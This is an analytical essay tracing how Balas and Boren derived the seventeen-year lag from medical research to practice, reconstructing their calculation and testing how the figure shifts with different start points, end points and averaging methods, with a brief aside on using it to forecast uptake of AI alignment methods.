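# The Seventeen-Year Estimate of the Lag from Medical Research to Practice: Its Origin, Its Evidence and Its Use in Forecasting Alignment Uptake

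## What does the seventeen-year claim say?

The seventeen-year figure is an estimate of how long medical research findings take to become part of ordinary patient care. Researchers, funders and health services usually quote it to argue that the process is too slow. E. Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, two researchers at the University of Missouri, gave the claim its usual form in 2000. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* contains the sentence "it takes an average of 17 years for research evidence to reach clinical practice", and credits the figure to earlier studies. Balas and Boren had reached it by adding up the durations of successive steps, taking most of those durations from other people's work. The article is mostly about the large volume of medical literature and how computers could help doctors use it.

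People have kept repeating the sentence for much longer than the rest of the article. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) reports that the article had 2,237 citations in PubMed, a public index of medical papers, in April 2025. The claim is still in everyday use. *Closing the research-practice gap*, a 2026 news item from Washington University in St. Louis, gives 15 to 17 years as the time that evidence-based programmes often take to reach routine practice.

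The seventeen-year figure is usually quoted with a second number. Green (2014), in *Closing the chasm between research and practice*, called the pair the most frequently quoted statistic on the gap between researchers and practitioners: seventeen years to turn 14 per cent of original research to the benefit of patients. On this account, about fourteen of every hundred studies eventually change care, after an average of seventeen years. The average excludes the other eighty-six, which never do. *Coproduction of Research Questions and Research Evidence in Public Health*, an article about preventing teenage drinking parties, also separates delay from loss, using "attrition" for findings that are never taken up and a length of time for those that are.

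Delay and loss need different remedies. A faster journal would shorten the wait but would do nothing for a study that was never submitted. Requiring researchers to publish their negative results would prevent some studies from being lost, without shortening the wait. The usual wording could easily lead a reader to suppose that the remaining 86 per cent are still on their way to practice. The 14 per cent figure is derived separately, from a series of loss rates.

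### The path from a study to routine use

Health researchers use *translation* to mean the whole process by which research findings become care that patients receive. Balas and Boren laid it out as a sequence of steps, and Green goes through the same steps with commentary.

The lag begins when researchers finish a study. They may submit it to a journal, but Green notes that researchers never submit some negative results because they know that editors prefer positive ones. The journal's editor sends the manuscript to other specialists for peer review, then accepts or rejects it. After publication, indexers add the article to a bibliographic database, such as the US National Library of Medicine's Medline, so that a search will find it. According to Green, each of these early steps takes months.

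Indexing matters because there is so much to read that a paper no search can find will probably go unread. Balas and Boren cite an estimate that a physician who wanted to read everything of potential biomedical importance would have to read about 6,000 articles a day. A general physician who wanted only to keep up with the relevant journals would still have to read 19 a day, every day of the year.

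No working doctor does that, so others have to condense the literature. Systematic reviewers gather the studies on a question and assess them together, and textbook authors summarise what they take to be settled. Professional and public bodies issue *guidelines*, which are formal recommendations to clinicians. This work takes years, and the result can be poor. Balas and Boren cite a survey of how 13 surgical textbooks and review journals handled staging for stomach cancer, the classification of how far the disease has spread. Three described outdated systems and two described none.

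Routine use comes last and also takes years. A clinician who knows a recommendation must still judge whether it fits the patient, and trials can give little basis for that judgement. Balas and Boren's article gives an estimate that only 4 to 13 per cent of the patients who had coronary bypass surgery in the late 1990s would have qualified for the trials that established its value. Green reports that practitioners' main complaint about guidelines is that results from controlled trials may not hold in their own settings. Forgetting also plays a part. A pooled analysis of 33 studies, with 1,547 clinicians and 54,693 patients, found that prompting physicians raised their performance on preventive care by 13.1 per cent, so ignorance probably did not explain all of the shortfall.

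The sequence is a simplification. Green himself calls it the "Pipeline Fallacy", the notion that research flows one way, from controlled experiments to finished instructions. He thinks practitioners and communities ought to shape the questions from the start. Real cases also skip steps. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach* that clinicians may not follow a guideline, and that marketing or medical education can carry a trial's results into practice without one. Balas and Boren still placed their durations along this sequence, so their total can't be understood without it.

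### Start points and end points

A *time lag* is the number of years between a stated *start point* and a stated *end point* on the way from research to use, such as the publication of a trial and the issue of a guideline. Many people who quote the seventeen years state neither. Thomson and colleagues collected recent versions of the claim, and the start point differs between them. One team writes of the adoption of new treatments, another of research evidence, and a third of scientific discoveries, which may come many years before anyone has a treatment to test. All three give a lag of about seventeen years.

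The end point is even vaguer. "Reaching practice" could mean that a few hospitals have adopted something, that a professional body recommends it, or that most of the people who should receive it do. *Uptake*, the share of eligible patients who receive a practice, measures the last of these. In the part of the calculation they did themselves, Balas and Boren used 50 per cent uptake as their end point, and they asked in the same article whether half was good enough to count as success. Their start point was the *landmark trial*, the study that a later author picks, with hindsight, as the first convincing evidence for a practice. Two careful people could pick different trials.

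The lag can be measured much more strictly than this. Alper and colleagues have published a plan for a study of 159 articles reporting trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production in patients with chronic kidney disease. They will measure the time from the earliest date on which a trial's results were public, whether in a journal, a preprint or a trial registry, to the first systematically derived recommendation that uses those results. They acknowledge that this more precise endpoint is only a proxy for what clinicians do.

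### One case: eye examinations for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, according to *Eye Exam for Patients With Diabetes (EED)* from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an American body that measures the performance of health plans. Early treatment lowers the risk of losing sight, and doctors can find the patients who need it by examining their eyes.

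Balas and Boren used the yearly eye examination for patients with diabetes to argue that medicine had hardly become faster at adopting new findings since 1843. In that year Oliver Wendell Holmes urged doctors in Boston to wash their hands before examining pregnant women, and the profession took decades to agree. For the eye examination, their landmark was a randomised trial, reported by the Diabetic Retinopathy Study Research Group in 1981, that linked early treatment to better outcomes. The American Diabetes Association published eye-care guidelines in 1988. Balas and Boren measured uptake with HEDIS, the standard measures NCQA uses to compare health plans. In the 1997 data, 38.4 per cent of patients with diabetes had had the examination.

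The 1981 report concerned photocoagulation, a treatment that directs intense light at the diseased retina, whereas the 38.4 per cent comes from HEDIS, which counts examinations. Balas and Boren linked the two themselves, which is reasonable because doctors must find the damage before they can treat it. The year the percentage describes is also uncertain. HCFA's *HEDIS® Data Release*, from the federal agency that ran the Medicare insurance programme, explains that the Medicare data the agency began to collect in January 1997 described care in 1996, and the 38.4 per cent probably reflects a similar delay.

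If the end point is the guideline, the time lag is seven years, from 1981 to 1988. If the end point is use in half of patients, nobody could have given the lag in 2000, because the national rate had not yet reached half. NCQA's *Eye exam for patients with diabetes* lists the rate for every year from 1999 to 2022 by type of health plan. Among members of commercial health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which generally steer their members to a fixed network of doctors, the rate was 45.3 per cent in 1999 and first passed half in 2001, at 52.1 per cent. That makes the lag twenty years, so changing only the end point nearly triples it.

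The lag also changes with the choice of start point or patients. Preferred provider organisations (PPOs), which usually give members a freer choice of doctor, passed 50% much later than HMOs did. *CDC annual trends*, a table of state figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggests an earlier date. In 1995, more than half of adults with diabetes in Alabama, Alaska, Arizona and Arkansas had already had a dilated-eye examination within the past year.

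| Start point | End point | Patients counted | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report, 1981 | Guideline, 1988 | None (the end point is a document) | 7 years |
| Guideline, 1988 | Half examined, 2001 | Commercial HMO members | 13 years |
| Trial report, 1981 | Half examined, 1995 or earlier | Adults with diabetes in four US states | 14 years at most |
| Trial report, 1981 | Half examined, 2001 | Commercial HMO members | 20 years |
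| Trial report, 1981 | Half examined, 2006 | Medicaid HMO members (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 25 years |
| Trial report, 1981 | Half examined, 2019 | Commercial PPO members | 38 years |

The rows of the table give lags from seven to thirty-eight years, and one group of plans with one threshold happens to give seventeen. Relias Media's *Accountability produces results, says NCQA report* gives rates for the plans that had reported their results publicly for three years. In 1998, seventeen years after the trial report, those plans had reached 49 per cent. But they were the plans that had improved most, and they had stood at 45 per cent in 1996, well above the national 38.4 per cent that Balas and Boren used.

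Uptake can also fall back below the halfway mark after crossing it. Commercial HMOs fell to 48.8 per cent in 2003, recovered, peaked at 57.7 per cent in 2010 and stood at 51.6 per cent in 2022, slightly lower than when they first crossed. If the end point were two thirds of patients, the lag for these plans would exceed 41 years, and the figures give no sign of when it would end. NCQA cautions that its series does not account for changes in the measure, which may explain some of the movement. Medical advice has also changed. Current recommendations allow an examination every one to two years for patients with normal results and well-controlled blood sugar, so some people who miss a yearly examination are getting the recommended care, and 100 per cent uptake of the old yearly standard is no longer the goal.

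Anyone forecasting how soon AI developers will adopt methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, faces the same choices. Because alignment has a short history, the forecaster would naturally look for a *reference class*, a set of past cases that provides a starting estimate. Medicine is an obvious candidate because its researchers have spent decades measuring how long good evidence takes to change what professionals do, and because seventeen years is an easy figure to remember. To apply that figure to AI, the forecaster would have to decide which event marks the start of the lag for an alignment method, and what share of developers must be using the method for the lag to end.

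## How did Balas and Boren arrive at seventeen years?

Balas and Boren state the seventeen-year figure in a single sentence, with seven references and a diagram, and explain part of the calculation in the next paragraph. Because the sentence begins "Studies suggest", a reader could easily suppose that several earlier researchers had each timed the whole journey from research to practice, and that seventeen years was the average of their results. Thomson and colleagues read it roughly that way. They say the article first reports earlier studies with an average of 17 years, then adds a separate analysis that gives 15.6 years.

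None of the seven references followed a finding all the way to routine care. Four concern research that is lost along the way, which is the subject of the 14 per cent figure. The other three concern delay, but each covers only one stage of the path, either the wait at a journal, the wait for an index entry, or the wait until experts recommend a treatment. Balas and Boren supplied the last stage themselves, from a calculation about nine medical procedures. That calculation gave 15.6 years, nearly all of the seventeen.

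Balas and Boren did not print every step of their calculation, so the elapsed years, the yearly gain for each procedure and the final addition below are reconstructed from the numbers and references they did print.

### Nine procedures and one average

For each procedure, Balas and Boren named a landmark trial and found a figure for current use. For influenza vaccination they chose a 1968 comparison of live and killed vaccines, and for vaccination against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, a 1977 trial in the New Guinea highlands. For heart attacks they chose a 1971 trial of streptokinase, a thrombolytic (clot-dissolving) drug, and a 1982 trial of propranolol, a beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart). For mammography they used a 1982 report on deaths from breast cancer ten to fourteen years after screening, and for cholesterol screening a 1984 trial on preventing heart disease.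 For the faecal occult blood test, which looks for hidden blood as a sign of bowel cancer, they used a 1986 controlled trial. The last two procedures were eye examinations and foot care for people with diabetes. The trial cited for foot care tested whether educating patients prevents amputations.

The figures for use come from equally varied sources. The rates for eye examinations, beta blockers and mammography come from NCQA's 1997 data, and both vaccination rates come from a 1997 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The cholesterol screening rate comes from a 1995 National Institutes of Health publication, and the occult blood test rate from a 1992 national household survey. The thrombolysis figure comes from a press release that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 1989 when it approved a new clot-dissolving drug. The foot care rate comes from a 1998 article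 in *Drug Topics*, a trade magazine. All of these appear in one column as the "current rate of use", although the oldest source is nine years older than the newest.

Balas and Boren then divided each rate of use by the number of years between the landmark trial and the reported use. For mammography, the trial report appeared in 1982 and 70.4 per cent of eligible women were having the examination according to the 1997 data, so use rose by 70.4 percentage points in 15 years, or about 4.7 points a year. The article does not list the end year they used for each interval. If each interval ends in the year the usage source was published, the results for the nine procedures are as follows.

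| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use | Year of usage source | Years elapsed (reconstructed) | Points gained per year (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccination | 1968 | 55% | 1997 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Thrombolytic therapy | 1971 | 20% | 1989 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% | 1997 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% | 1997 | 16 | 2.4 |
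| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% | 1997 | 15 | 4.1 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% | 1997 | 15 | 4.7 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% | 1995 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Faecal occult blood test | 1986 | 17% | 1992 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% | 1998 | 5 | 4.0 |

The nine yearly gains average 3.19 percentage points, which Balas and Boren report as 3.2. At that rate, use rises from zero to 50 per cent in 15.6 years, which matches their published figure. They assumed that nobody was receiving a procedure when its landmark trial appeared and that use then rose by the same amount every year. Both assumptions are open to doubt, as is the choice of procedures.

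Balas and Boren very likely did the calculation in the table above, because other ways of dating the usage figures do not give a mean of 3.2. Taking 1997 as the current year for all nine procedures lowers the mean to 3.0, and taking 2000, the year of the article, lowers it to 2.4.

In the foot-care row, Balas and Boren date the landmark trial to 1993, but the paper they cite for it appeared in the *American Journal of Surgery* in 1989. Either the date or the reference must be wrong. The calculation clearly used 1993, because using 1989 would lower the yearly gain for foot care from 4.0 points to 2.2 and the printed average of the nine to 3.0.

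### The links of the delay chain

The 15.6 years run from the publication of a landmark trial to use in half of patients. Balas and Boren wanted to show the steps in between and the wait before publication, so they set out a *delay chain*, a series of durations between a study's submission to a journal and the routine use of its findings. They took the durations for the early and middle steps from three earlier papers.

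The figures for the delay at the journal come from P. D. Kumar's *Publication lag intervals* (1992), a two-page paper in the *Journal of the Association of Physicians of India*. The durations usually credited to Kumar are 0.5 years from submission to acceptance and 0.6 years from acceptance to publication. Balas and Boren mention neither number in their prose, so these are the least certain figures in the estimate. They can't be far wrong, though. If 15.6 years fall after publication and the total rounds to 17, the steps before publication must take between 0.9 and 1.9 years, and Kumar's two figures add up to 1.1.

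Other measurements of the same wait are similar. Balas and Boren also cite a study of *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal, whose accepted papers waited an average of 316 days for publication in 1982 and 206 days, or a little under 0.6 years, in 1992. John Ioannidis found that trials of AIDS treatments that began between 1986 and 1996 took a median of 0.8 years from first submission to publication, and half took between 0.6 and 1.4 years.

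The chain has no duration for the time between finishing a study and submitting it. Ioannidis found a median of 1.4 years for that step in the same AIDS trials, longer than the entire wait Kumar reported. If Balas and Boren had counted from the end of the study and used a similar figure, their total would have been about eighteen years.

The next step after publication is indexing, where the source is R. K. Poyer's *Time lag in four indexing services* (*Special Libraries*, 1982). In their prose, Balas and Boren include this step in a single minimum of 6.3 years for evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, citing Poyer together with a study of heart-attack treatments by Elliott Antman and colleagues. The lower of the two figures from Antman's study is 6 years, which leaves 0.3 of a year, or about four months, for indexing.

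In 1992, Antman and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* that compared the pooled results of randomised trials of heart-attack treatments with the recommendations of clinical experts. The longest stage that Balas and Boren borrowed, usually written as 6 to 13 years, comes from this study. Alper and colleagues still list that range among the current estimates, as the time from the publication of clinical trials to their use in guideline recommendations.

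Both ends of the range, 6 and 13 years, seem to describe the same drugs rather than a spread across many treatments. Balas and Boren report from Antman's study that experts took 13 years to recommend thrombolytic drugs after the publication of trials that indicated they worked. Morris, Wooding and Grant, in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a 2011 review of studies of time lags, report that a review of the evidence on thrombolytic drugs took 6 years to lead to a standard recommendation. If both accounts are right, the 13 years are counted from the trials and the 6 years from a later review of them.

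That matters because this link in the chain starts when a trial enters a database. By this measure, a trial's results would wait 13 years, and the six years would apply only once somebody had reviewed them. Balas and Boren also note that new treatments took more than 10 years to appear as recommendations in medical textbooks. They still used the lower figure of 6.3 years, which they call a minimum.

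Antman's study also includes a case that a chain of delays cannot represent. According to Morris and colleagues, doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive measure for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective, so there was no favourable trial for practice to lag behind.

Balas and Boren put the last step, from reviews and textbooks to use in half of patients, at 9.3 years. They had no study of this step, so they subtracted the 6.3 years from the 15.6 and called the remainder the time needed to implement the evidence.

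| Step | Years | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to acceptance | 0.5 | Kumar, as usually quoted |
| Acceptance to publication | 0.6 | Kumar, as usually quoted |
| Publication to database entry | 0.3 | Poyer, inferred from 6.3 minus 6.0 |
| Database entry to reviews and textbooks | 6.0 (range 6.0 to 13.0) | Antman and colleagues |
| Reviews and textbooks to use in half of patients | 9.3 | Balas and Boren, 15.6 minus 6.3 |
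| Total (reconstructed) | 16.7 | Sum of the rows above |

The total rounds to seventeen. It excludes some durations that Balas and Boren mention in the same passage, such as the 4 to 6 years that Douglas Altman and Steven Goodman found newer statistical methods take to collect 25 citations in the medical literature. That finding supports only the general impression of slowness.

### Why the middle links cancel

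Adding five durations from four sources looks like a way of building up an estimate piece by piece, and an error in any piece ought to carry through to the total. Here most of the pieces drop out. The 9.3 years is whatever remains of the 15.6 after the indexing and review steps, so adding those steps back simply restores the 15.6. If *x* stands for the time that evidence takes to get from publication into reviews and textbooks, the sum is:

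Total = 0.5 + 0.6 + *x* + (15.6 − *x*) = 1.1 + 15.6 = 16.7 years

The total is 16.7 years for any value of *x* up to 15.6, so it would be the same whether Antman and colleagues had found a wait of one year or fifteen. Poyer's study of indexing does not affect the total either, so Kumar's is the only one of the three borrowed papers that does. It contributes 1.1 years. The other 15.6 years, about 93 per cent of the total, come from the nine procedures.

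The split between 6.3 years for reviews and guidelines and 9.3 years for implementation is therefore weak evidence of where the delay lies. With Antman's upper figure, the same data on use would give 13.3 years for the review stage and 2.3 for implementation. The larger saving would then seem to lie in writing reviews and guidelines faster, rather than in persuading doctors to follow them sooner.

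The 9.3 years is also hard to interpret as the time that implementation takes. In the chain, doctors act on evidence only after it reaches the textbooks, but the calculation behind the 15.6 years assumes that use rises at a constant rate from the day of publication. At 3.2 percentage points a year, about 20 per cent of patients would already be receiving a procedure when the evidence reached reviews, 6.3 years after the trial. The 9.3 years is the time that use would then take to rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

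The procedures came into use before textbooks covered them. The occult blood test had reached 17 per cent of patients six years after its landmark trial, and foot care had reached 20 per cent in what Balas and Boren counted as five years. Both intervals are shorter than their minimum time for evidence to reach reviews. Presumably some doctors were already using these procedures before the landmark trials, or learned of the results from sources other than reviews and textbooks.

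### Does the figure rise to 23 years?

Morris and colleagues noticed that Balas and Boren had used only the lower end of the 6-to-13-year link. They wrote that accounting for the whole range changes the estimate "from between 17 years to 23 years". Replacing 6.0 with 13.0 and leaving the other links unchanged gives 23.7 years, which is presumably where their 23 comes from.

The mistake is leaving the other links unchanged. The 9.3 years was a remainder, not an independent observation, so it has to shrink when the review stage grows. The table below compares the two methods. Its middle row uses ten years as a round figure for the delay of more than ten years in textbooks.

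| Database entry to reviews and textbooks | Remainder after subtraction | Total with the remainder recalculated | Total with the remainder fixed at 9.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 years | 9.3 years | 16.7 years | 16.7 years |
| 10.0 years | 5.3 years | 16.7 years | 20.7 years |
| 13.0 years | 2.3 years | 16.7 years | 23.7 years |

The rates of use also count against the longer total. Without the 1.1 years at the journal, the corrected chain would have a typical procedure reach half of patients 22.6 years after its landmark trial. Four of the nine procedures had already passed half when Balas and Boren took their figures, three of them in much less time: cholesterol screening within 11 years, and mammography and beta blockers within 15. The fourth, influenza vaccination, may have taken longer than 22.6 years, but its 29 years is an upper limit because it could have passed half at any time before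 1997. The five slower procedures might eventually have raised a proper average above 22.6 years, but the evidence for that would be their own rates of use, not the longer wait for textbooks in Antman's study.

Morris and colleagues object that many published averages add the delay for one stage, measured in one field, to delays for other stages measured elsewhere, so that a poor estimate in one study passes into the next. The objection is fair in general, and Balas and Boren did this when they applied a delay from heart-attack drugs to vaccinations, cancer screening and foot care. Their subtraction happened to remove the resulting error from the total, but that error remains in the 6.3 and 9.3 years, which people can still quote separately.

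A total of about 23 years would be justified if an independent study of the last stage had found that use reached half of patients about nine years after the evidence entered the textbooks. Morris and colleagues looked for such work, but the only one of the 23 papers in their review with implementation in practice as its end point was Balas and Boren's own article. Diabetic eye examinations offer a rough comparison. In commercial HMOs, the stage after the guideline took 13 of the twenty years, and the twenty-year total is close to the 21 years implied by the calculation's rate for this procedure.

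The total does change with the average yearly gain across the nine procedures, and small corrections are enough to shift it. If the foot-care trial is dated to 1989, as the reference indicates, the average falls to 3.0 points and the total becomes 17.8 years, which rounds to eighteen. If foot care is left as printed and the three NCQA rates are dated to 1996, the year of care they probably describe, the average rises to 3.3 points and the total falls to 16.3 years, which rounds to sixteen. With both corrections, the total is 17.3 years, which rounds to seventeen.

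## What does the figure measure, and how sturdy is it?

The seventeen-year figure is a projection of the time from a landmark trial's submission to a journal until half of eligible patients in the United States receive the procedure the trial tested. Balas and Boren averaged it over nine procedures, using rates of use from sources published between 1989 and 1998. Seven of the nine are preventive: two vaccinations, three screening tests and two kinds of check on people with diabetes. The other two are drugs for heart attacks. The nine include no surgical operation, cancer treatment or psychiatric care.

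The figure is a projection because Balas and Boren did not observe any of the nine procedures crossing the halfway mark. Five had not reached it when they took their figures. These are *censored cases*, whose lags are known only to exceed a certain length. On the published dates, these lower limits range from 5 years for foot care to 20 years for pneumococcal vaccination. The other four had passed the mark at some earlier date that the sources do not give, so their lags have only upper limits.

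Five of the nine lags are longer than five years, so the median is too, but the data put no upper limit on it. Any more exact estimate depends on the assumption that use rises in a straight line from zero.

### From trial to bedside, not from bench to bedside

The seventeen-year calculation starts with a clinical trial, after somebody has discovered the treatment, developed it and judged it worth testing in people. It includes no laboratory work, although people often call the figure the time from bench (the laboratory) to bedside.

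*Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a National Academies report on the quality of American health care, misstated the lag's starting point only a year after Balas and Boren's article. It cited them for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" from "the discovery of more efficacious forms of treatment". More than twenty years later, one of the articles that Thomson and colleagues collected still counted the lag from scientific discoveries.

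Balas and Boren's own references show how late their start point is. The 1982 mammography paper reported deaths ten to fourteen years after screening, so the women in that trial must have had their first mammograms around 1970 or earlier. The 1968 influenza paper compared two kinds of vaccine that already existed. The 1981 eye-care paper was about the clinical application of findings the research group already had.

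If Balas and Boren are roughly right about the later part of the process, the whole process from the laboratory onward must take well over seventeen years, so the label understates it. A funder who believed the label might also spend money on speeding up drug development to shorten the seventeen years, although the figure does not cover that stage.

### Nine lags and three averages

Dividing 50 by a procedure's yearly gain gives how many years it would take to reach half of patients. The result is 8.5 years for cholesterol screening, 10.7 for mammography, 12.1 for beta blockers and 12.5 for foot care. It is 17.6 for the occult blood test, 20.8 for eye examinations, 26.4 for influenza vaccination, 28.1 for pneumococcal vaccination and 45 for thrombolytic drugs. The slowest procedure would take more than five times as long as the fastest.

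The mean of these nine lags is 20.2 years and the median is 17.6. Balas and Boren's 15.6 is lower than both because they averaged the yearly gains first and then divided:

Time from the average gain = 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years

Average of the nine times = (8.5 + 10.7 + … + 45.0) ÷ 9 = 20.2 years

If one procedure gained 5 percentage points of use a year and another gained 1, they would reach 50% use in 10 and 50 years, an average of 30. Their average gain of 3 points a year would instead give 16.7 years. Averaging the gains always gives a shorter time than averaging the years, unless all the gains are equal, because a fast procedure raises the average gain a lot while a slow one can lower it only a little.

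Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 15.6 years is how long average uptake across the nine procedures would take to reach 50 per cent. At that point only four of the nine would have passed 50 per cent, with cholesterol screening at 92 per cent and thrombolytic drugs at 17. People who say that research takes an average of seventeen years to reach practice presumably mean the average of the nine separate times, which is 21.3 years including the 1.1 years at the journal. Using the median instead gives a total of 18.7 years.

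The 15.6-year estimate is fairly stable when any one of the nine procedures is left out, ranging from 14.5 years (without thrombolytic drugs) to 17.5 (without cholesterol screening). But there are only nine procedures, and their gains vary widely. If they were a random sample of medical procedures, which they are not, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the average gain would correspond to a lag of about 11 to 25 years.

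### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

Researchers who study how new practices spread usually find that uptake follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few clinicians know about a practice, speeds up as they learn from one another, and flattens when most of the people who are likely to adopt it have done so. A common equation for the curve is the logistic:

Uptake after *t* years = *K* ÷ (1 + *A*e^(−*rt*))

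Here *K* is the ceiling on uptake, *A* sets how low uptake starts and *r* sets how fast it climbs. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, *A* = 49 and *r* = 0.26, uptake starts at 2 per cent and reaches 50 per cent in year 15.

Suppose somebody measures this imaginary procedure once and draws a straight line from zero through the measurement, as Balas and Boren did. If they measure in year 5, when uptake is 7 per cent, the line reaches half in year 36. If they measure in year 10, at 22 per cent, it reaches half in year 23, and in year 20, at 79 per cent, it does so in year 13. Uptake actually reaches half in year 15, so a straight line can be wrong by a factor of two or more, depending only on the year of the measurement. Balas and Boren's nine rates of use run from 17 to 70.4 per cent, so the procedures were probably at quite different points on their curves when they were measured.

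Influenza vaccination among people aged 65 and over follows part of the S-shape closely. CDC's *Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination Coverage Levels* reports that uptake stayed between 22 and 30 per cent from 1973 to 1985, apart from a jump to 38 per cent during the swine flu campaign of 1976–77. It rose from 32.9 per cent in 1989 to 52.0 per cent in 1993, nearly 5 points a year. CDC's *Reasons Reported by Medicare Beneficiaries for Not Receiving Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccinations* gives 65 per cent for 1997. McKnight's Senior Living (2018), a trade publication, reported from official figures that the rate had held fairly steady since 1997 and stood at 69.8 per cent in the first nine months of 2017. By then, Balas and Boren's line for influenza vaccination would have reached 93 per cent.

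Yet their line crosses the halfway mark in 1994, only a year or two after the real curve did. It is far too low in 1973 and far too high in 2017, but happens to be about right in between. CDC suggested several reasons for the rapid rise, including greater acceptance of preventive care among practitioners, more places offering the vaccine and, in 1993, the start of Medicare payment for it. The line assumes the same gain every year, so it can't reflect the effects of such events.

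The next table compares the nine lines with observed uptake.

| Procedure | Years to half on its own line | Year the line reaches half | Observed uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol screening | 8.5 | 1992 | 46% in 1986, 58% in 1988 |
| Mammography | 10.7 | 1992 | 70.4% in the 1997 data |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 12.1 | 1994 | About two thirds when NCQA first reported it, 98% of privately insured patients in 2006 |
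| Diabetic foot care | 12.5 | 2005 | 20% in the 1998 source |
| Faecal occult blood test | 17.6 | 2003 | 17% in 1992 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 20.8 | 2001 | First passed half in 2001 (commercial HMOs) |
| Influenza vaccination | 26.4 | 1994 | 41.7% in 1991, 52.0% in 1993 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 28.1 | 2005 | 28.2% in 1993, 45% in 1997 |
| Thrombolytic drugs | 45.0 | 2016 | 52.5% of eligible patients in 1990, 27.6% in 2006 |

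The lines did well for beta blockers and, at first, for eye examinations. The line for beta blockers reaches 99 per cent in 2006. The medical news site MDedge reported that 98 per cent of privately insured heart-attack survivors over 35 left hospital with a prescription for a beta blocker that year, as did 94 per cent of patients in Medicare managed care and 88 per cent in Medicaid managed care. MDedge also reported that NCQA then stopped collecting the measure because nearly every patient was receiving the drug. For eye examinations, the line and the actual rate in commercial HMOs both reached 50 per cent in 2001, but the line would have been at 98 per cent by 2022, when the actual rate was 51.6 per cent.

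Pneumococcal vaccination rose by about 1 percentage point a year between 1985 and 1989 and by about 4 points a year between 1993 and 1997. If it continued at close to the later pace, it passed 50 percent around 1999, about six years before the line reaches that level.

Balas and Boren's extrapolation fails worst for thrombolytic drugs. Their line reaches 50 per cent use in 2016, 45 years after the 1971 trial. The US National Registry of Myocardial Infarction enrolled more than 1.3 million patients with the kind of heart attack for which these drugs are suitable. Its report, *Trends in reperfusion strategies* (2008), found that 52.5 per cent of eligible patients received them in 1990. By 2006 the share had fallen to 27.6 per cent, because hospitals had moved to a different treatment, in which a doctor opens the blocked artery with a balloon. The share of patients who had that procedure rose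 from 2.6 to 43.2 per cent over the same years. A forecaster using the line would have expected the drugs to reach half of eligible patients in 2016, although they had done so by 1990 and were being replaced by 2006.

Part of the gap between 20 per cent in 1989 and 52.5 per cent in 1990 probably exists because the two figures count different patients. The registry's percentage covers only patients eligible for treatment on arrival, a little over half of those it enrolled. If the same fraction was eligible in 1990, the drugs reached about 30 per cent of all enrolled patients that year, which is closer to the earlier figure.

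### Which trial, and which year

Thrombolytic drugs also show how much the measured lag depends on the choice of landmark trial. Balas and Boren chose a European trial of streptokinase from 1971. Ketley and Woods (1993), in *Impact of Clinical-Trials on Clinical-Practice*, instead credit several large trials published between 1986 and 1988 with showing that the drugs reduce deaths. English cardiologists seem to agree. Cook, Packer and colleagues, in *Influences upon the diffusion of thrombolysis for acute myocardial infarction in England*, asked them what had driven the treatment's spread, and they said that two large trials of the 1980s, GISSI and ISIS-2, had strongly influenced its initial spread over three years. They were giving opinions in hindsight, some with a prepared timeline in front of them, so this is only moderate evidence about what changed their practice.

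The disagreement is about what counts as convincing evidence. If the trials of the early 1970s were good enough, doctors ignored an effective treatment for some fifteen years. The 13-year delay that Antman and colleagues found in experts' recommendations supports this view. If doctors could not reasonably have been sure until 1986 or 1988, researchers spent most of the lag producing the evidence, and doctors acted on it within a few years.

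If the start point is moved to 1986, the 20 per cent in the 1989 press release implies a gain of 6.7 points a year, and half of patients would receive the drugs after 7.5 years instead of 45. If the start point is 1988, the gain is 20 points in a single year, more than three times the annual gain for cholesterol screening, and the average over all nine procedures falls to 9.4 years.

Balas and Boren took their 65 per cent figure for cholesterol screening from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Recommendations Regarding Public Screening for Measuring Blood Cholesterol* (1995), but the figure comes from a 1990 survey. Using 1990 instead of 1995 raises the estimated growth in screening from 5.9 to 10.8 percentage points a year.

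The same series of surveys contradicts the assumption that use starts from zero. *Change in cholesterol awareness and action* (1991), which reports telephone interviews with about 4,000 adults in each round, found that 35 per cent had had their cholesterol checked by 1983, the year before the landmark trial appeared, and 46 per cent by 1986. CDC's *State-Specific Changes in Cholesterol Screening and Awareness* gives 58 per cent for 1988, so screening probably passed half in 1987, three years after the trial rather than eight and a half. The yearly gain was about 3.7 points at first, then 6 and then 3.5. These gains are consistent with an S-shaped curve, although four surveys are too few to establish a shape.

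The vaccination figures also predate their source, because CDC's *Pneumococcal and Influenza Vaccination Levels Among Adults Aged ≥65 Years* (1997) used data from a 1995 survey. The table below applies these corrections and the foot-care date but keeps Balas and Boren's method, including the start from zero.

| Change to the calculation | Years from trial to half of patients | Total with 1.1 years at the journal |
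|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Foot-care trial dated to 1989 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Cholesterol survey dated to 1990 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Thrombolytic drugs counted from 1986 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Thrombolytic drugs counted from 1988 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Foot care from 1989, with vaccination, cholesterol and NCQA rates dated to the years they describe | 13.6 | 14.7 |

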